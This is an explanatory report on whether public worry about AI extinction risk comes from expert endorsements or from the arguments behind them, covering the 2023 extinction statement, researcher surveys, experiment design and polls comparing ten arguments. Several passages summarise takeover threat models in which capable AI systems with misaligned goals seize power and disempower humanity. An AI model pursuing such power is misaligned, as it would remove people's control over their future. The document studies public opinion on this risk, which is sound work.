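# Expert warnings and arguments as causes of public concern about AI risk

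## What did the 2023 statement tell the public, and what did it leave out?

Some of the scientists who develop artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI systems could cause human extinction. The public learns of this danger mainly by hearing that prominent scientists are worried, or by hearing an explanation of how the harm could come about. News reports and campaigns often combine the two, so when someone becomes more worried about AI, it is hard to tell whether they trusted the scientists or were convinced by the explanation. Since 2023, researchers and pollsters have run a few studies relevant to this question.

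The best-known warning is a single sentence from May 2023. It carried hundreds of names, many of them famous, and no reasoning.

### The statement and its signatories

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The whole statement is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

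Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people working in AI had signed the statement by the day of its release, and TIME later reported more than 500. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The third prizewinner, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and neither had any of Meta's leaders.

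The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is largely a list of credentials. It mentions people who wrote the standard textbooks, the two most cited computer scientists, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The organisation's website sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Altman in the second group. The signatures provide different kinds of evidence. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers, while Altman was running a company that sells the technology.

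In the preamble, the organisers gave two reasons for keeping the statement so short. They wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a "succinct" statement might open up discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts share the concern. A view is common knowledge when the people who hold it also know that the others hold it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

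Hendrycks also wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the particular risks and what to do about them. A long menu of proposals, he said, "dilutes the message". Columbia Journalism Review, less kindly, said the statement was only 22 words long because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had asked for a specific remedy, a six-month pause in developing the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures but few from the leading AI companies.

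The statement is too short to explain how any of the signatories reached the conclusion they agreed on. It contains no account of how AI would cause extinction, no probability and no date. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war shows how serious the signatories think the danger is, but not why they think so. The press release adds little. It credits the coalition with "establishing" extinction risk from AI as one of the world's most important problems, which treats the signatures as proof. Roose wrote at the time that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how AI would cause such disruption.

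### The argument that the statement left out

Explanations did exist. One of the most common appears in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from a research group in Berkeley, California, under the name "competent non-aligned agents". In slightly adapted form it has four steps:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Nobody will work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
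3. Because the systems are more competent than people, they will gain the power to achieve their goals, and people will lose control.
4. The systems will then direct the future in ways that conflict with human welfare, and humanity may go extinct.

Carlsmith (2022) gives a shorter version of the core idea in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which is that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were faulty, might by default have an incentive to disempower humans. Disempowerment could mean extinction, but it could also mean permanent powerlessness. AI Impacts' own version ends with AI systems in control of the future and doesn't mention extinction.

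Readers can dispute particular steps in an argument, and AI Impacts lists several objections to this one. AI systems may turn out to have harmless goals. An advantage in competence may not outweigh all other sources of power. The reasoning also seems to apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals and are more capable than any individual, yet few people expect a corporation to end humanity. AI Impacts' longer page on the argument, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), calls the reasoning "suggestive but not watertight". Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, wrote an essay on weaknesses in the argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*.

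The statement and the four steps are examples of two kinds of influence. An *endorsement cue* is information that particular people or groups hold a view, without their reasons for it, such as "Hinton and Bengio signed." *Argument content* is the reasons given for a view, whoever gives them. The four steps are the same argument content whether they come from Hinton or from an anonymous leaflet.

*Deference* is believing something because a person or group thought to know better believes it. An endorsement cue is part of a message, and it can affect readers without making them defer. Someone who sees Hinton's name may decide that the subject is worth reading about, and then make up their own mind.

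*P(doom)* is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of extinction alone, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can also mean existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Shendruk's example is a September 2026 post by the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. She objects that such a number sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it. A P(doom) given without reasons is an endorsement cue, because readers learn how strongly an expert believes something but not why.

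### The survey behind the 5% figure

A few hundred signatures cannot show what AI researchers in general believe, because the statement recorded only agreement. The most widely quoted evidence of their views comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they wrote to every researcher they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered respondents $50 each and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%.

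Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also divided 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that someone eventually builds machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column below comes from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025.

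| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, e.g. extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

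In the second row, the group that read the narrower question gave higher answers, as also happened in the 2022 survey. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The narrower question may have drawn higher answers because it mentions a cause, which makes the danger easier to imagine. If so, a few words of argument affect even researchers' answers.

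In January 2024 the result reached the public in headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Later studies have used the figure too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, adapted the first question in the table and used the researchers' 5% as its point of comparison. The headlines left out that the three direct questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

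Second, telling the public that "experts say 5%" reports the median accurately but misleadingly suggests that the experts agree. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, and the means are much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of the 671 researchers who were asked about other people's worries, 55% attributed concern about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

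Critics have attacked the sample and the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her invitation to take part, and suspected that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. Others objected that AI Impacts had taken money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone.

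Grace answers that a response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. Her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that extinction would come up, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her strongest point is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to take part out of alarm. That makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the result, though it doesn't show what the 85% who never replied would have said.

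The objections to the survey's questions are harder to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would occur. His complaint also applies to the 2023 statement, since signatories, like respondents, could agree for unrelated reasons.

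Grace and colleagues report that answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Their respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. They also cite a 2023 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues showed college graduates the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking about existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked without this comparison. Grace doubts that researchers would react this way, because those who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates (a median of 9%). But being worried may also lead people to think about the subject more.

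The estimates also depend on which experts are asked. In that same 2023 study, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the people who signed the statement, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

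### Why the difference matters

If Hinton and Bengio announced that they had been wrong about extinction, people who believed in the risk because the two of them did would lose their reason for believing it and should become less worried. People convinced by the four steps would want to know which step was wrong, and without an answer they would have much less reason to change their minds.

Suppose engineers found a reliable way to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. The second step of the argument would fail, and anyone the argument had persuaded of the danger should reconsider at once. Someone relying on the experts would have no reason to reconsider until the experts changed their view.

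Expert opinion may already be shifting. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the figures do not measure a change in opinion. But the second result gives people who defer to AI researchers some reason to be more worried, even if they learn nothing new about how AI could cause harm.

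Many people's beliefs probably rest on both trust and argument. Few readers can check whether developers can control an AI system's goals, so a person who has followed all four steps may still be taking the second on trust.

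## How can an experiment separate who says it from what is said?

Asking people whether trust or argument changed their minds doesn't work well. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that when a survey asks people how information changed their attitude, they often seem to report the attitude itself rather than how much it changed. Someone who has always feared AI may say that Hinton's warning made them more fearful, even if it had no effect. Researchers get a better answer by randomly assigning people different texts. The groups are alike on average before they read anything, so if their answers afterward differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

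### The four-arm design

An *arm* is one of the groups in an experiment to which the researcher assigns people at random. The simplest design that can separate an endorsement cue from argument content has four:

- The control arm reads neither.
- The cue-only arm reads that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the 2023 statement, and nothing about their reasons.
- The argument-only arm reads the four steps by which capable AI systems with the wrong goals could take control from people, with no author's name attached.
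- The combined arm reads both texts, word for word the same.

Everyone then rates their concern about extinction from AI on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a *factorial experiment*, which varies two or more things independently so that the researcher can measure the effect of each and how the effects combine.

The experiment has to keep the wording fixed while changing the source. *Prompt engineering a large language model with evidence-based persuasive features* (2026), a pilot study, compared versions of texts about depression that were identical except for an opening line crediting a source such as the World Health Organization. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared them with an actor's recordings of the same words.

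Suppose the four arms give these average concern scores (the numbers are invented):

| | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| **No cue** | 40 | 46 |
| **Cue** | 44 | 47 |

The cue adds 4 points on its own but only 1 among people who also read the argument. The argument adds 6 points on its own but only 3 when the cue is present. The *interaction* is how much one factor's effect changes when the other is present. Here it is −3, whether calculated from the cue's effects (1 − 4) or the argument's (3 − 6). If the two effects had added up, the combined arm would have scored 50.

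An experiment with fewer arms could have led to different conclusions. With only the argument-only and combined arms, the names would seem to add just 1 point. With only the control and combined arms, a researcher would see a 7-point rise but couldn't divide it between the names and the argument. Even all four arms don't give one correct division. Counting the names first attributes 4 points to them and 3 to the argument, while counting the argument first attributes 6 to it and 1 to the names. Averaging the two orders gives main effects of 2.5 points for the names and 4.5 for the argument.

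Experiments often leave out one of the arms needed to separate the source from the argument. Dür (2018), in *How interest groups influence public opinion*, tested whether people respond to campaign groups' arguments or to the groups' names, using a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. No participants in that experiment saw a name without an argument, so he ran another in which people learned only that a group supported or opposed the Paris climate agreement. But that experiment included no arguments, and it used a different topic and a partly different set of countries, so the two together don't measure the interaction between name and argument.

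### What the interaction can mean

A negative interaction, as in the example, suggests that the cue and the argument partly substitute for each other. Readers may rely on the names when they haven't heard the reasons, and rely on them less once they have. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. A negative interaction could also arise because people already near the top of the scale have little room to move, or because people with two texts to read skim both.

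If the interaction is zero, each text has the same effect whether or not people also read the other. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, came close to this result with 48 messages on 24 political issues. American partisans responded to the arguments just as much when they learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side.

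A positive interaction means that the source and the argument strengthen each other. A famous name may get people to read an argument carefully, or a good argument may convince them that the expert knows the subject. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information on social media* (2026), a systematic review, found such effects in two of four relevant papers. In one, health experts were most persuasive when they gave good advice, such as directing people to an HIV testing service they could use at once. Experts who gave poor advice could be less persuasive than non-experts.

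Names can also change how people read identical content. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower, out of 100, when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman might likewise find the four steps less convincing after seeing his name, and only the combined arm could detect that.

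### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a measure of how widely they spread around the average. Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expect. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, in either direction, when there is no effect. To compare two arms whose true averages differ by *d* points, the number of people needed in each arm is:

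2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ *d*²

By this formula, detecting the 4-point effect of the cue alone takes about 610 people per arm. An interaction combines four averages instead of two, and each has its own random error, so the 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 3-point interaction therefore takes about 2,180 people per arm, or more than 8,700 in all.

| Comparison in the example | Size in points | People needed per arm |
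|---|---|---|
| Argument alone against control | 6 | 270 |
| Cue alone against control | 4 | 610 |
| Argument added to cue | 3 | 1,090 |
| Interaction | −3 | 2,180 |
| Argument alone against cue alone | 2 | 2,450 |
| Cue added to argument | 1 | 9,800 |

Most people would ask whether the argument or the experts' names have more effect on concern. Answering that takes four times as many participants as showing that the names have any effect.

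With only 610 people per arm, the experiment would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the interaction. Only unusually large estimates would be statistically significant, so the significant ones would average more than 5 points, when the true figure is 3. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that, in a balanced experiment, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of the estimate of a main effect. Detecting the interaction with the same power therefore takes 4 times as many people if it is as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if it is half as large.

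To find out whether the argument changes the cue's effect, a researcher has to test the difference between the cue's effects with and without the argument. In a small study, the cue may have a statistically significant effect alone but not beside the argument, even if the argument doesn't weaken it. For example, if the cue added 2.5 points in both settings, about half of experiments with 610 people per arm would find exactly one of the two effects significant.

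Researchers can use fewer people if they ask about concern both before and after people read the texts. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required numbers fall by almost two thirds, to about 780 per arm for the interaction. But the earlier question may show people what the experiment is about, or make them reluctant to change their answer.

### Cues that carry reasons and arguments that carry authority

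Random assignment ensures that the texts caused the difference between groups, but not that they did so in the way the researcher intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe a version of this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. When a survey calls a fictional country "a democracy", people also change their beliefs about where it is, so their answers may partly reflect its supposed location. Dafoe and colleagues found any awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

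The names on the 2023 statement could have similar side effects. Someone who reads that Hinton signed may suppose that he saw something alarming at Google, or that dangerous systems already exist. A reader who thinks "he must have good reasons" is not a problem for the experiment, because that is deference, which the cue-only arm should capture. But if Hinton's name reminds people of an interview in which he explained the danger, they are also getting arguments.

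To check for this, a researcher can ask participants in every arm about beliefs that the cue shouldn't affect, such as whether today's AI systems can already escape human control. If the cue-only arm answers differently from the control arm, participants have inferred more from the names than an endorsement. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract didn't solve the problem. Specifying background details helped, but only for those details and closely related ones. Stories in which chance decides the feature under study worked better, but they are a poor fit for endorsements, because people wouldn't defer to an expert whose opinion was decided by chance.

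Arguments can also carry signs of authority. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) used a language model to write its persuasive texts, with instructions to include two expert sources and a quotation from an expert. The text against geoengineering therefore cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That was reasonable for a study of labels, but texts written this way would bring expert endorsement into a condition meant to test arguments alone. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the passages about AI risk came from different well-known writers, including Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, so the reasoning and the author changed together.

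Removing the names helps, but fluent, technical prose still makes the writer seem like an expert. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025) similarly assumes that people judge a source's expertise partly by comparing its claims with the evidence they have. No wording can completely prevent readers from inferring expertise from the text, but a researcher can ask readers of the anonymous version who they think wrote it and how much that person knows.

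### Weak arguments and placebo texts

Suppose the anonymous argument raises concern by 6 points. Readers may have followed the four steps and found them convincing, or they may have noticed only that somebody had written a long, serious text about AI killing everyone. An *argument quality test* compares strong and weak arguments for the same claim to see whether readers respond to the reasoning. The weak text might say that AI could cause extinction because computers keep getting faster and new inventions often go wrong. If it raised concern by 5 points, only 1 of the 6 points would depend on the better reasoning.

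Dür tested both weak and strong arguments about a trade agreement. The weak ones were deliberately generic, for example that the agreement would benefit the economy, while a strong one gave a figure of 150,000 new jobs. Support for the agreement was 40% among people who read no argument, 46% among those who read a strong argument in favour, and 19% among those who read a strong argument against. The weak arguments had little effect. Dür also paired the sources' names with the weak arguments, in case the strong ones had hidden the names' effect, but the names again made no detectable difference.

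Still, an exact figure like "150,000" can impress readers who don't ask what reasoning produced it, and they may even take it as a sign that an economist calculated it. For AI risk, the strong and weak texts should be equally detailed and frightening, but differ in whether the conclusion follows. Other readers should rate the texts beforehand to confirm that people can see the difference. The experiment must also keep the control arm, because a bad enough argument can push people away from its conclusion. Comparing the strong text only with the weak one would then make the strong one look more effective than it is.

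Differences in length also confound the comparison. An argument takes perhaps 200 words and an endorsement 20, so participants who read only the argument spend longer thinking about AI and read harder prose. Adding arguments to a text also doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) reports that adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive in experiments on railway construction, renovation and health checks. A reader who finds one of the four steps silly may therefore be less persuaded than someone who read only the other three.

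Researchers can deal with part of this problem by giving the control group a *placebo argument* to read instead of nothing. This is a text of similar length and difficulty that gives no reason to believe the claim. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebo texts, since any single text may itself affect the results.

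The subject of the placebo passage also matters. A passage about music controls for the effort of reading, while one about harmless uses of AI also controls for thinking about AI. The expert cue can have a placebo too, such as a sentence saying that Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award, without mentioning their views on risk. Afrouzi and colleagues similarly played some people presidential speeches with no ideological content.

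### People who have already heard the warnings

Since May 2023, many people in the control arm will have seen headlines about the statement, and some will have watched Hinton explain his fears. Their average of 40 already includes any effect of that exposure, so the experiment measures only what one more exposure adds. If a warning has already reached and persuaded nearly everyone, an experiment will find almost no effect.

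Dür found that in the United Kingdom, where the trade agreement had drawn little attention, 48% of those who read the strong argument in favour supported it, compared with 14% of those who read the strong argument against. In Germany, where campaigners had been most active and people felt best informed, the gap was 14 points, compared with 34 in the United Kingdom. Germans may have differed in other ways, but across the three countries the strong argument against the agreement also had no effect on people who considered themselves very well informed.

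Earlier exposure can make the effects of both the cue (who says it) and the argument look smaller, and can change which looks larger. The experts' names received far more publicity in 2023 than any particular argument, so experiments since then have probably underestimated the cue's effect more than the argument's. Asking participants beforehand what they have heard helps a little, but people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways. A better test would use an endorsement that hardly anyone knows about yet, such as a survey of scientists released that week.

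Some participants won't take in the text. After Dür's experiment, 42% to 45% of those who had read that their country's main business association favoured the agreement said the association strongly supported it, compared with 31% of the control group. A cue that participants barely notice will appear to have little effect, even if it would have changed their views had they noticed it.

An average can also hide opposite effects. If the signatures raise concern by 8 points among people who trust technology leaders and lower it by 8 points among an equal number who don't, their average effect is zero. The researcher should ask about trust before showing the texts, as Dür did. He found only one small effect of this kind, for the business associations.

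### Answers that please the researcher

People who have just read a warning about extinction can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and may give it. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. They told some participants what the researchers were trying to show, and the measured effects didn't change. A large effect in an ordinary online survey is therefore unlikely to come from participants trying to please the researcher. The study is weaker evidence about small differences between groups, or about a talk where the speaker is in the room when the audience answers.

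### Different outcomes give different answers

Concern about AI can mean a higher estimate of the probability of extinction, a stronger feeling of worry, or more support for regulation. These don't always change together. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, while agreement that reducing it should be a global priority, which had almost no room to rise, went from 93% to 96%.

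The choice of outcome measure can also favour one of the texts. The 2023 statement is about priorities, so news of who signed it is most directly relevant to whether governments should act. The four steps are more relevant to how likely the disaster is. An experiment that asks only how likely people think the disaster is may therefore make the argument look stronger, and one that measures only support for action may make the cue look stronger.

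Even the sign of the interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose people in the control arm put the chance of extinction at 1%, the cue alone doubles that to 2%, the argument alone triples it to 3%, and both together produce 6%. The interaction is positive in percentage points, because adding the separate effects to the 1% baseline gives only 4%, but there is no interaction in ratios, because two times three is six. Researchers should choose the outcome and the scale before they see the data.

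### What "relative weight" refers to

Even after all these precautions, finding that the argument moved people by 6 points and the cue by 4 would not be enough to conclude that arguments matter more than experts. Older experiments on party politics show why. In the *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"*, Bullock (2011) compiled factorial experiments that varied party cues and another factor, and reported effects as percentages of the answer scale's length.

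| What people judged | Effect of changing the party cue | Effect of changing the content |
|---|---|---|
| Health-care policy, in a long news article | 9–11% | 21–28% |
| Welfare policy, read by strongly partisan students | 25–43% | 15–21% |
| Military intervention in South Korea | 12–22% | 5–12% |
| One political candidate | 3% | 23% |
| Two competing candidates | 10% | 1–2% |

The bottom two rows come from the same article. The candidate's voting record mattered far more than his party when students read about him alone, but far less when they compared him with a rival. In most of these experiments, "content" meant what a policy would do or where a candidate stood. Only the one on South Korea varied the reasons for a decision. The table is therefore poor evidence about argument content, though it is good evidence that the relative influence of source and content depends on the materials.

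The same would hold for AI. Replacing Hinton and Bengio with two unknown professors would probably shrink the cue's 4-point effect, and a clumsier version of the four steps would shrink the argument's 6-point effect. There is also no common unit for matching the dose of an endorsement to the dose of an argument. To generalize about arguments and endorsements, a researcher has to test many of each, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did with their 48 messages, and report how much the effects vary. With a single text of each kind, a difference between 6 points and 4 shows only that one version of the four steps moved one group of readers more than one list of names did.

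## What happened when expert opinion was tested beside nine other arguments?

The closest thing to a direct comparison between experts' opinions and the reasons for worry is a set of 2024 polls by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young. They had just compiled AI Impacts' list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, one of which is that experts think so. They were curious whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. They reported the results in September 2024 in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where they called the project "small and scrappy" and warned that they had done no careful analysis or error checking.

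### How the polls worked

Grace and Young polled about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They recruited Americans through Positly, an online service for finding survey participants. Each person did the following:

1. They estimated P(doom), which in these polls meant the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, causes humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered".
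2. They read one of eleven texts.
3. They answered whether they understood the text, what they thought of it, and how compelling they found it on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. They estimated P(doom) again.

Some people typed their estimates into a box, some moved a slider, and some pressed buttons marked with ranges such as 5–25%.

Nine of the texts gave reasons why AI might be dangerous, and one was a placebo about music. The expert text has two steps, which appear in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The first is that AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk and some social scientists are best placed to judge the risk. The second is that the median members of these groups often put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction or similar disempowerment.

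The expert text is an endorsement cue with almost no argument content, because it doesn't explain how AI would cause the harm. It gives a number without naming any experts, whereas the 2023 statement had famous names and no number. Nobody read the expert text together with one of the other arguments, so the polls can't show whether expert opinion and argument strengthen or weaken each other. Grace and Young also don't say whether they assigned the texts at random.

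### Expert opinion came last

In the main round, 20% of people raised their P(doom) after reading, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer as before. The average rise, excluding the placebo, was about 1.3 percentage points. The mean estimate before reading was 24% and the median was 11%, so the typical argument hardly changed people's estimates. The table groups the eleven texts by how effectively they raised P(doom).

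| Text | Main idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | Top group |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and spreads access to them | Top group |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | Top group |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI would dominate humans in the same way | Middle group |
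| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with the wrong goals take control | Middle group |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to AI systems that make them better | Middle group |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones may do great harm | Low |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies kinds of competition that can end badly for everyone | Low |
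| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Low |
| Music (placebo) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | Low (third worst) |
| Expert opinion | Experts give extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of about 5% | Worst |

The texts in the top group are about familiar human processes getting out of control. The four-step argument about competent AI systems with the wrong goals ranked in the middle. The arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest did roughly worst, which is some evidence that the public responds to the quality of reasoning.

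Grace found it interesting that expert opinion came last, because people so often cite it in public to justify concern about extinction. The 5% in the text could explain this result, which at face value means that the public doesn't care what AI experts think.

### Why people who trust experts might have lowered their estimates

Most participants already thought the risk was higher than 5%. If they believed the experts knew better, they had good reason to lower their estimates.

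Suppose that each reader takes a weighted average of their own estimate and the experts' figure, where *w* is the weight they give to the experts:

new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × 5%

*w* ranges from 0, for a reader who ignores the experts, to 1, for a reader who defers to them completely. The table shows the results for readers who start at 1%, 11% (the participants' median) and 24% (the participants' mean).

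| Starting estimate | After giving experts a quarter of the weight | After giving them half | After deferring completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 11% | 9.5% | 8% | 5% |
| 24% | 19.3% | 14.5% | 5% |

Only the reader who starts at 1% becomes more worried. The other two lower their estimates, and the more they trust the experts, the larger the drop. Averaging odds instead of percentages would change the size of these shifts but not their direction. Grace and Young ranked the texts by how much they raised P(doom), so readers who started above 5% and deferred to the experts counted against the expert text.

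Very little deference to the experts would have been enough to put their text last. For a group with a mean of 24%, the formula gives an average change of −19 × *w* points. If readers gave the experts only a tenth of the weight, the average would fall by 1.9 points, whereas the other texts raised it by about 1.3.

The version of the list that AI Impacts posted on 13 August 2024 gives the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%", while the 15 August version gives only the 5%. A reader of the results quoted the 5% wording as the one used in the poll. If some participants saw the range instead, it would have lowered their estimates further, and even someone whose estimate was 1% would have had no clear reason to raise it.

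The two figures also don't measure quite the same thing. Participants estimated the danger on the assumption that humanity develops very advanced AI, but the expert text contains no such assumption. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of very advanced AI could accept the experts' 5% as the overall risk and answer 10% without contradiction.

The reader who raised the problem of the 5% suspected that people overstate their P(doom) to begin with. The reader argued that the world would look different if the median American really expected a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe. On this view, participants first gave a careless high number, then corrected it using the experts' figure. Their answers fell, but they may have been just as worried as before.

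Distrust and deference would leave different patterns in the answers. If readers deferred, their answers should have moved toward 5%, whether they started above or below it. But some of this movement would happen anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low number the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time. The readers' answers should therefore be compared with those of people who started at similar levels but read the music text. Grace and Young have published the individual responses, so anyone can make this comparison.

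### The same 5% in a different poll

A second small comparison suggests that the figure can lower people's estimates without making them feel less concerned. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study from early 2025 in which 100 Americans each read one of four texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, another online service. He wanted to find effective messages for a mass movement on AI safety.

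Wilson's expert text also cited the survey of AI researchers, but described most of them as giving "at least" a 5% chance of extinction or another catastrophic outcome. It also said that the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and named well-known signatories of the open letter calling for a pause. The other texts included an explanation of why AI systems might pursue harmful sub-goals, a comparison of humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a story about people gradually losing control of AI.

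People reported how the text had changed their concern and their support for federal regulation, rather than giving a probability. Wilson scored the answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more), with 0 meaning no change.

| Text | Average change in concern | Average change in support for regulation | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1 min 37 s |
| Literal goals and harmful sub-goals | 1.24 | 1.60 | 3 min 5 s |
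| Eight-year-old with a company | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3 min 11 s |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4 min 11 s |

Nobody who read the expert text reported being less concerned, although it included the 5% figure. It scored higher on concern than two of the three arguments and took about half as long to read. The three arguments averaged 1.49, almost the same as the expert text. But with 25 people per text, the margin of error on that comparison is about half a point either way, and the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant.

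Wilson's method also made reported increases in concern more likely. The scale had three answers for more concern and only one for less, there was no control group, and people are poor judges of how much a text has changed their minds. Besides citing experts, his expert text described AI as a possible slow-moving catastrophe that gradually undermines institutions, so it didn't test the effect of expert opinion alone. The pilot is reasonable evidence that citing the 5% doesn't reassure people, but it can't show whether expert opinion raises concern more than arguments do.

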